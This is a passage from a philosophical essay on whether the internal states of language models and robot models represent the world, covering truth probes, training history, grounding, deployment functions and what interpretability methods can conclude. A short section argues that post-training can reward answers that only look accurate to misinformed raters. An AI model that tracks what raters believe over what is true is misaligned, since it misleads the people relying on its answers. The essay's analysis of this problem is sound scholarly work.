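The loss is lowest, at 0.61, when the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7. A model that gave "yes" a probability of 0.1, in line with the medical evidence, would have a loss of 1.64, so pretraining would penalise it for the more accurate answer.

Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans tested models on 817 questions of this sort in 2021. The best model answered 58% truthfully, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on these questions before post-training, which improved it greatly. We would expect this if post-training introduces a new standard.

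However, post-training arguably selects for tracking what raters believe rather than what is true. If the raters share the misconception about knuckles, they will prefer the false answer, and training will reinforce it. This differs from the frog's case because a pellet that looks like a fly doesn't feed the frog, while an answer that only looks accurate to the raters still earns the full reward.

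Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that careful raters look things up, so the facts largely determine which answers they prefer. This seems right where raters are reliable, but much less so where they tend to make the same mistake. Their argument works better when a model learns to write software and the reward depends on whether the program passes its tests, because a program that merely looks correct to a person won't pass a good test.

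### What a truth probe could show

Probes offer a way to find out what a model's states track. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to separate true statements from false ones, and reported accuracies of 71–83%. But a probe that works on ordinary statements could be reading something other than truth, because most true statements are also familiar and widely believed. Researchers need statements on which these properties differ:

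| Statement | Often written | Widely believed | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cracking your knuckles causes arthritis | Yes | Yes | No |
| Paris is not in Peru | No | Yes | Yes |

A probe for familiar text should accept the first two statements, a probe for common belief should accept all three, and a probe for truth should accept the first and third.

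The results so far are mixed. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found in 2023 that probes trained on ordinary statements often failed on negated ones, which suggests they may have been detecting something other than truth. More encouragingly, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found the same year that in larger models a single direction separated true from false statements across several topics. It worked even on some negated statements where the true ones were less probable as text than the false ones. The direction was therefore not simply tracking how familiar the text was, though it could have been tracking what people commonly believe. Moving the activity along this direction could make a model treat a false statement as true. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues tested a kind of probe designed to detect truth without labelled examples. When the text mentioned the opinion of a character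 called Alice, the probe often detected her opinion instead.

Even if a probe classified popular misconceptions as false, the model might still be tracking what careful writers say rather than what is true. Nitish Joshi and colleagues suggested in 2023 that models become truthful partly by learning to recognise the kind of writer who tends to be right. To separate truth from expert opinion, researchers would need cases where the experts were wrong. Until the 1980s, for example, most doctors thought that stress and stomach acid caused ulcers, but we now know that a bacterium causes many of them. A network trained only on older text would probably get this wrong.

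A network that repeats the errors in medical writing about ulcers could still represent ulcers rather than the writing. A medical student in 1975 would have made the same errors, and her beliefs were certainly about ulcers. Sharing the errors of one's sources is therefore weak evidence about content. On the teleosemantic view, content depends on why training kept the state, which researchers can investigate directly. They could train two copies of a model on questions that raters often get wrong, rewarding one copy for the raters' preferred answers and the other for measured outcomes. If the same internal state developed differently in the two copies, the difference would show which standard had shaped it in each.

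### Whether training is the right kind of selection

Training adjusts one network a little at a time, whereas natural selection works through many organisms reproducing and dying. This difference probably isn't a serious objection to the idea that training can give a network's states functions, since a person's brain also learns by adjusting itself, and Shea and others count learning from feedback as a source of functions. But it is a reason not to assume that every useful-looking state has a function, because training may have left some in place as by-products.

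Coelho Mollo and Millière report another objection, made by the philosopher Jumbly Grindrod in 2024, that it would be odd if a "relatively marginal procedure" like post-training made the difference between having content and lacking it. Models are already impressive after pretraining, and they owe most of their abilities to it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that ability and content are separate questions, since a simple animal can have states that represent the world and a very capable system might have none.

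Their reply is sound, but Grindrod's point about timing raises a further question. Marks and Tegmark found their truth direction in models that had only been pretrained. If a state already exists before anyone rewards accuracy, post-training may only strengthen its influence on the answers. In biology, feathers probably kept dinosaurs warm before they helped any of them fly, and selection later gave them the second function. A state that began by tracking patterns in text could acquire the function of tracking the world in the same way.

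If content depends on history, two networks with identical weights can differ in whether their states represent anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a network whose random starting weights happen to match those of a fully trained language model. It would give the same answers, but they conclude that its states would represent nothing, because no process had selected them for anything. Even a little subsequent training could begin to change that. The case adapts Donald Davidson's Swampman, an exact copy of a person created by a lightning strike. Many philosophers regard such cases as a reason to reject historical theories of content altogether.

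### Cameras, bodies and robots

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that neither images nor a body are necessary or sufficient to solve the grounding problem. In their view, they aren't necessary because post-training for accuracy could ground a model that has only ever received text. To show that images aren't sufficient, they discuss CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions. CLIP succeeds when it pairs a picture with its own caption, even if the caption is wrong. If someone has labelled a photograph of a waxwork "the president", matching the two counts as correct.

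This verdict is hard to reconcile with Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument about Othello-GPT. If tracking the board is the most efficient way to predict moves, then tracking dogs may be the most efficient way to match thousands of different dog pictures with captions that mention dogs. They say only that it is doubtful whether CLIP could become grounded in this way. Anyone who accepts the argument for text should probably be less doubtful about CLIP.

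The first version of their paper made the point about the senses with a more extreme case, in which implants record everything millions of people see, hear, feel and do from birth. A network trained to predict the next few seconds of these recordings would connect the word "football" to rich representations of kicking one. But Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that, like a language model, it would have learned only from recordings of other people's contact with the world. They accept that the recordings would contain far more information about the world than text does.

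A robot body can also be irrelevant to the content of a network's states. In SayCan, a system from 2022, a language model breaks a request such as "bring me an apple" into steps, and separate software moves the robot. Whether the apple arrives doesn't affect the language model's weights, so the body has no effect on what the model's states were selected for. By contrast, in a 2020 experiment by Felix Hill and colleagues, a simulated agent looked at an unfamiliar object, was told "This is a dax", and then had to pick up the dax after the objects had moved. The agent earned a reward only for picking up the right one. Coelho Mollo and Millière have little doubt that the agent's states referred to the objects in its virtual world.

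Vision-language-action models bring this kind of training to real robots. They take in camera images and a written instruction, and produce movement commands for the robot. RT-2 and OpenVLA began as models trained on text and images, then were trained on data about robots' actions. In 2026 Coelho Mollo and Millière added Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π series to their examples. They argue that training keeps some of these models' states because those states help bring about particular results in the world.

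The strength of the case depends on how the robot learns. Most of these models learned largely by imitating recordings of robots under human control, so training rewarded them for moving as the operator had. This is also prediction from human records, and it raises the same question as predicting text. The case is stronger when the robot's own results affect its training. In late 2025, Physical Intelligence trained a model called π*0.6 partly on its own successes and failures at jobs such as making espresso and folding laundry. If a state survives this training because it helps the robot grip a cup, then the cup itself helped select it. A person may still judge whether an attempt succeeded, but whether the robot grips the cup doesn't depend on that judgment.

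### Other views of reference

All of these arguments look for a connection between a particular state and a particular thing. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, thinks this picture of reference is too simple even for people. We can't look inside someone's head to check what her words are connected to, so we judge that she is talking about Paris because she can tell the French city from the one in Texas, answer questions about it, accept corrections and return to the subject later. Rhee calls this pattern a referential profile. People build their profiles partly from perception and memory, whereas a language model could have only a derivative one, extracted during training from the traces that human practice leaves in language.

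On this view, a model's reference could be secure in some domains and poor in others, so "Do its words refer?" wouldn't have a single answer. The model might keep track of cities very well but be much worse at distinguishing smells. This fits the uneven results on sensory and bodily concepts better than an all-or-nothing view does. But a profile describes what a speaker can do with a word, and Bender and Koller could grant the octopus all of those abilities and still deny that it means anything by its words.

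Rhee also discusses philosophers who locate reference in a community's use of words. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued in 2024 that the words a model receives already have a history of referring to things, so the text isn't meaningless form. We can use the name "Peano" to refer to the mathematician while knowing almost nothing about him, because other people's use of the name leads back to him. A model's words might refer in the same way. This would make its sentences meaningful, but it wouldn't show that any of its internal states represents anything, so it can't support explanations of the model's behaviour in terms of representations.

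Some critics reject the whole approach. In a comment on the 2026 summary by Coelho Mollo and Millière, Wolfgang Stegemann argued that no causal relation, however complex, amounts to meaning. A thermometer doesn't understand temperature, even though its reading correlates with it. John Searle defended a similar view in 1980 with his Chinese room thought experiment, in which a person who knows no Chinese produces good Chinese answers by following a rulebook. Another reader, Wojciech Kryszak, asked how a language model differs from an industrial controller, which engineers also tune until its internal states guide it to success.

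Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept much of this, because they don't claim that language models understand anything. Cells in the visual cortex represent edges without understanding them, and perhaps a well-tuned controller represents a furnace's temperature in the same minimal sense. The remaining disagreement is about whether a representation can exist without understanding. If it can't, neuroscientists are also wrong to say that single cells represent edges, and the objection applies to much of cognitive science as well as to language models.

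## Whether theories of representation must change for networks, and what that does to the borrowed methods

Philosophers developed their theories of representation for animals, and it isn't obvious that the same theories suit networks. Dimitri Coelho Mollo addressed this question in his talk *Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks* at the July 2026 meeting of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology (ESPP). Researchers could apply existing theories to networks unchanged, adjust them, or replace them with a substantially different theory made for networks. Coelho Mollo thinks that existing theories are unlikely to apply unchanged, and that adjusting them is plausible but unproven. A replacement might be the adjusted theory under another name, or it might be so different that researchers would no longer have a reason to use the methods of cognitive science.

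### Applying or adjusting existing theories

Coelho Mollo doubts that existing theories of representation apply unchanged to networks. Text-trained networks get all their information about the world through people, and training may not be the right kind of selection. How serious these problems are depends on the theory. A theory that counts only natural selection excludes networks, but it also needs extra work to explain what a person represents after learning something last week. Shea's theory already counts learning from feedback, so it may need no change for a robot that learned to grip cups from its own successes and failures. Coelho Mollo's argument is most convincing for models trained only on text.

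Under an adjusted theory, a network could represent the world through indirect contact with it, and training would count as a kind of learning. Coelho Mollo adds that the network's states must be about the world, not just about people's representations of it. Training must also have kept those states because of the facts, not because of people's beliefs about them. Rewards for working programs seem to meet these conditions, while rewards from misinformed raters don't. One model may therefore have some states that represent the world and others that represent only popular opinion.

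If the adjustments fail completely, a network's states represent only how certain groups of people represent the world. A state that is active for "uranium" would then be about the idea of uranium shared by the people who wrote the training text.

Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, argues that language models don't directly represent the world, but a class of appropriate texts that their makers have constructed. Klein (2025), in *What Do Language Models Model?*, argues that they are models of their training text and not of human abilities, because human language relies on a more powerful format for computation than transformers support. Both arguments concern what a language model as a whole is a model of. Its internal states could still be about something else, just as an actor improvising as a physicist is imitating a way of talking but may do it by thinking about uranium.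 Klein accepts that language models can represent complex structures in the world.

### Replacing them

Iwan Williams proposes a different theory in *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026). Instead of etiological functions, which come from a thing's history, Williams prefers "deployment functions" for AI systems, which are whatever people design, deploy or use the systems to do. A chatbot that people use to answer factual questions has that function even if its developers trained it only to predict tokens. Each component's function is whatever it contributes to the system's task.

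Something can have a function even if nobody knows what it contributes. Ancient Roman concrete lasts unusually well in seawater because some of its minerals form tiny plates that resist fracture. The Romans couldn't have known about the plates, but Williams argues that forming them was still the minerals' function, because that is how the minerals helped the concrete serve its purpose. In the same way, if a state helps a chatbot answer questions by carrying information about uranium, then carrying that information is the state's function, and the state misrepresents uranium when it fails to do so.

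Williams argues that this suits interpretability research, which usually aims to explain how a component contributes to what people now use a model for, regardless of what training selected it to do. Under the theory, even a network whose random weights happened to match a trained network's would have content as soon as someone used it.

However, content would then change with the user's purpose. Suppose a doctor asks a model what causes ulcers, and a historian uses the same model to find out what doctors believed in 1975. The same state could represent ulcers for the doctor and medical opinion for the historian, even though nothing in the network differs. Content would also depend on people, whereas Harnad had hoped to explain how a machine's states could be about things without human help. Nor can the theory explain what the states of a frog's brain represent, because a frog has no users.

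Williams keeps the idea that a representation has the function of carrying information, and changes only the account of where that function comes from. Whether we call this an adjustment or a replacement, it avoids the question of whether training is the right kind of selection.

A theory of content for networks can appeal to unfamiliar facts, but if those facts can't play the role of content, the theory is no longer about content. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, imagine someone who claims that a pet rock is saying that it's snowing. When a friend objects that the rock has no beliefs, intentions or conventions, the owner replies that rocks get their content in another way, from the position of their quartz crystals. Cappelen and Dever compare this with explaining a recession. Creatures without money or banks could have a recession if a decline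 in barter slowed their economy, but a recession couldn't consist in all of them needing haircuts.

According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, a theory of representation should distinguish content from mere correlation, explain how a state can be wrong, identify which states have content, and help researchers predict what happens when they change those states. A theory that did all of this would support the same kind of explanation that cognitive scientists give for people, even if networks acquired their content in a way no animal does. Coelho Mollo's warning about leaving cognitive science behind therefore applies only to theories that change what content explains.

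In *Intro to the Symposium*, Sprevak and Fallon (2026) summarise an argument by Nina Poth and Annika Schuster that AI researchers already have a fundamentally different concept of representation, with its own standards for content, error and use. Poth and Schuster's argument seems right when researchers apply the word to any pattern of activity. It fits the Othello experiments less well, because they tested for both use and error.

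### What each method needs

Most of the borrowed methods would still work if content turned out to be different in networks, because they don't depend on a theory of content. Hubel and Wiesel could measure which bars of light made a cat's cells fire without knowing what makes a cell's activity represent anything. But the theory may affect what researchers can conclude. The table is based on the worst outcome for language models, in which their states represent only human representations.

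| Method | What it needs | What would survive |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural experiments | Behaviour, with controls for other ways to pass | Findings about what the model can do |
| Questionnaires and self-reports | Behaviour, and a trait or state that causes the answers | Predictions of behaviour, and evidence that reports depend on internal states |
| Analysis of the task | A function, such as predicting text | Predictions about which tasks are hard |
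| Similarity comparisons | Structure | The match with people, as a match between ideas of colour, for example |
| Decoding | Structure that carries information | The reading, perhaps with the label "widely believed" in place of "true" |
| Ablation and patching | Parts that researchers can change separately | All the causal results |
| Circuits and algorithms | Separable parts that carry out steps | The steps, though some variables may stand for something else |
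| Explanation by misrepresentation | Content | Mistakes about what people think, but not about the world |

Only the last method loses something that rewording can't restore. Suppose a model answers that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. The model has misrepresented joints if the internal state behind that answer is about joints. But if the state is about what people believe, it may be accurate, and the mistake is treating a record of opinion as medical advice.

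These diagnoses lead to different predictions about, for example, a model that a hospital uses to look for side effects of a new drug. If the model's states track what doctors think about the drug, it will miss whatever the doctors have missed. If they track the drug's effects, the model may detect a pattern in patients' test results that no doctor has mentioned. The hospital therefore has a practical reason to find out which is true.

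Researchers can describe a good deal without settling this. Giunti and Garavaglia's *From the Transformer to a Formal Semantics of Coordinated Transformations* (2026) treats each vector as referring to an object and each position in the vector as standing for a property. The weights refer to nothing, but they determine which properties a step preserves, replaces or combines. For example, if two positions stood for a verb's number and tense, a step might preserve the number and replace the tense. Giunti and Garavaglia take the interpretation as given and don't explain what makes it correct, so their description would be the same whether the properties belonged to the world or to people's ideas of it. But their assumption that each position has its own property is doubtful for trained networks, because single units often respond to several unrelated things.

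In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) propose basing interpretability on behaviour, because they consider current methods of matching internal states with beliefs and desires too fragile. Behavioural findings hold up well in the table, but in the hospital, behaviour might not distinguish the two possibilities until the doctors had missed something. Williams and colleagues recommend using behaviour to guide the search for mechanisms.

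### Doing without content

For deflationists such as Egan, who regards content as a gloss on an explanation, the table shows how little researchers would lose. According to Sprevak and Fallon, John Krakauer and William Ramsey take a related view of neuroscience, arguing that calling a brain state a "causal mediator" explains and predicts as much as calling it a representation. They want stronger evidence, such as how later computations use the state, before anyone uses the term "representation".

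In a discussion published by The Transmitter (2025), Rosa Cao took a more relaxed view, saying that scientists should be free to apply "representation" to states that have little to do with mental representations. The harm, Cao said, comes from switching between the two meanings and "pretending like we have an explanation when we don't".

This is good advice for someone reporting an ablation, who can say which component mattered without saying what it represents. It is less helpful to the hospital, because if a state merely mediates between the patients' notes and the model's answer, it has no standard of correctness and so can't be wrong.

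### Contents that people have no words for

The table is based on the assumption that a network trained on human records ends up with human ideas. Coelho Mollo and Millière also consider that it may track features of the world that match no human concept, because tracking them helps with prediction or earns a reward. Cappelen and Dever give the example of a community where people have begun to die younger. A data-mining system searches medical records, weather reports, traffic data and many other sources for the cause. It finds a single factor shared by some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent high-pressure system. The factor might be real even though no human word covers it.

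We don't need a new theory of content just because a network represents unfamiliar things. It could represent something we have no word for in the same way that a frog represents flies. It could also represent something familiar, such as geese, in a way that no animal does.

Contents like these would cause more trouble for decoding than the loss of grounding would. A probe learns from labels that people chose, so it can find only properties that people have thought of, or rough approximations to them. Othello-GPT's board was a mild case, because researchers began with the wrong labels for the discs. Sparse autoencoders can find a direction without labels, but someone still has to work out what the direction stands for. Ablation would be unaffected, because researchers can remove an unnamed state and measure the effect.

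Cappelen and Dever suggest two ways to handle a system's foreign content. We can find a human content that corresponds to it, as "I am in pain" corresponds to "ouch" even though the sentence reports pain and the exclamation expresses it. Or we can adopt the new content ourselves, for example by introducing a word for whatever the system is sorting by. Lee-Sun Choi argues that people can't understand an explanation built from concepts they can't translate, and proposes that similar structure makes translation possible. This proposal is more promising for concepts that have familiar neighbours, since networks trained on different data seem to match best in which things they place close together.

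### Fictional mechanisms

The components that interpretability researchers describe may be idealisations too. In *What's mechanistic in mechanistic interpretability?*, Kristian Barman and André Curtis-Trudel point out that these components are patterns in a network's weights and activity, not separate pieces of matter that exchange energy, like the cogs of a clock. Barman and Curtis-Trudel propose that researchers are working with "fictional mechanisms", deliberately idealised models that misdescribe what a network is made of but correctly capture how a change in one place would affect another.

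Physicists similarly treat gas molecules as points without size. This is false, but it predicts the pressure accurately unless the gas is very dense. A circuit might likewise be an accurate description for short sentences but not for long ones, so researchers have to find out where the idealisation fails. On this view, saying that a state is about uranium could be another idealisation, accurate enough wherever writers have their facts right.

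Calling the mechanisms fictional may go too far. The air in a hurricane keeps changing, so a hurricane isn't a separate piece of matter either, but it can still knock down a house. If changing a network's activity along one direction reliably changes its moves in a board game, that direction seems real in the same way.

### Living brains

Biological naturalists doubt that cognition can be separated from living material. Chirimuuta (2026), in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, calls a system practically medium-independent if it has a formal description that accounts for everything researchers have found the system can do and that could feasibly run on a fundamentally different material. A laptop qualifies, but Chirimuuta argues that a brain probably doesn't, because a medium-independent brain would have needed too many resources to evolve.

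Suppose you use your arm to send signals. If only "up" and "down" count, each position carries one bit. If the viewer can distinguish eight angles, each carries three bits, because 2³ = 8. But this code depends on how an arm moves, so it wouldn't work with a light switch. Brains evolved under tight limits on energy, which favoured signals that use as many of a cell's physical and chemical properties as possible. Chirimuuta cites estimates that a brain runs on about 17 watts and a large computing cluster on about 2 million watts. Simulating all the relevant chemistry on a digital computer would take far too much computing power, and networks that leave it out reproduce only some of what the brain does.

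Drayson (2025) objects that computation, in brains or anywhere else, means carrying out a formal system, which by definition doesn't depend on any particular material. Chirimuuta replies that engineers designed computers to carry out formal systems, but brains didn't evolve to do so. Neuroscientists can write formal models that leave out most of a brain's details, but this doesn't show that the brain carries out any of those models. Chirimuuta acknowledges that nobody yet knows how many details neuroscientists can safely ignore.

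If Chirimuuta is right, networks are poor models of whole brains, and comparing the two tells us less about people. But the methods may suit networks better than the organisms they were developed to study. Marr's separation of the procedure from the machinery assumes we can describe one without the other. Engineers designed digital computers to allow this, but a brain may have no sharp line between processing information and keeping its cells alive. Chirimuuta allows that networks may have an alien form of information processing that we might want to call cognition. Many networks outperform people on difficult tasks without reproducing the brain's chemistry.

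Much of the debate about living material concerns consciousness. *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* (2026) points out that it is often unclear which property of animals computers are supposed to lack, or why it matters. Objections about consciousness don't directly threaten claims about representation, because Coelho Mollo and Millière don't think a system has to be conscious to have representations. At the same ESPP meeting, Coelho Mollo also suggested that whether cognition depends on its medium may vary with what we want to explain. For example, we need chemistry to explain why alcohol slurs speech, but perhaps not to explain why people in a hurry mix up colours and shapes.

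### Agents with memory and tools

Many AI systems now combine one or more language models with a stored memory, search tools and programs they can run. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the content in such a system belongs to the model, a planning module, the temporary state of the whole system, or a series of actions over time. Even a model on its own may carry content in several kinds of vehicle. Mallory, in *Representation in LLMs*, finds content both in patterns of activity and in the distances between them.

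Suppose an assistant that books train tickets has a memory file listing a customer's home as Leeds, but she has moved to York. The assistant books her a ticket from Leeds. The model read the file correctly, but the file misrepresents where she lives, so an engineer should correct the file rather than change the weights. If the file had listed York and the assistant had still chosen Leeds, the fault would lie outside the file. Researchers can distinguish these cases with a version of patching, in which they swap the file for another and check whether the booking changes.

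The parts of this assistant also get their content in different ways. The words in the file already have meanings in English, training shaped the model's states, and engineers designed the program that looks up train times. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that we may need a modular theory, in which each component gets its content from its own history and role. Deployment functions extend easily to such a system, because people use the whole assistant to book tickets and every component contributes to that. A theory based on selection has more trouble explaining the content of a note the assistant wrote a minute ago, unless training selected the habit of writing such notes.

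Tools can also give a system more direct contact with the world. An assistant connected to a thermometer gets the temperature without anyone describing it. On a selection-based theory, however, this would affect what the model's states represent only if training had rewarded the model for using its instruments successfully. The same condition applies to a robot body.

Whether the assistant as a whole represents anything may depend on whether it is an agent. In another paper that Sprevak and Fallon summarise, Shea argues that an agent's representations have to be coherent in some sense, and that an agent needs a mechanism for keeping them so. If the memory file lists the customer's home as York, the calendar lists it as Leeds, and the assistant has no mechanism for reconciling them, each record may represent where the customer lives, but the assistant as a whole has no single representation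 of it.
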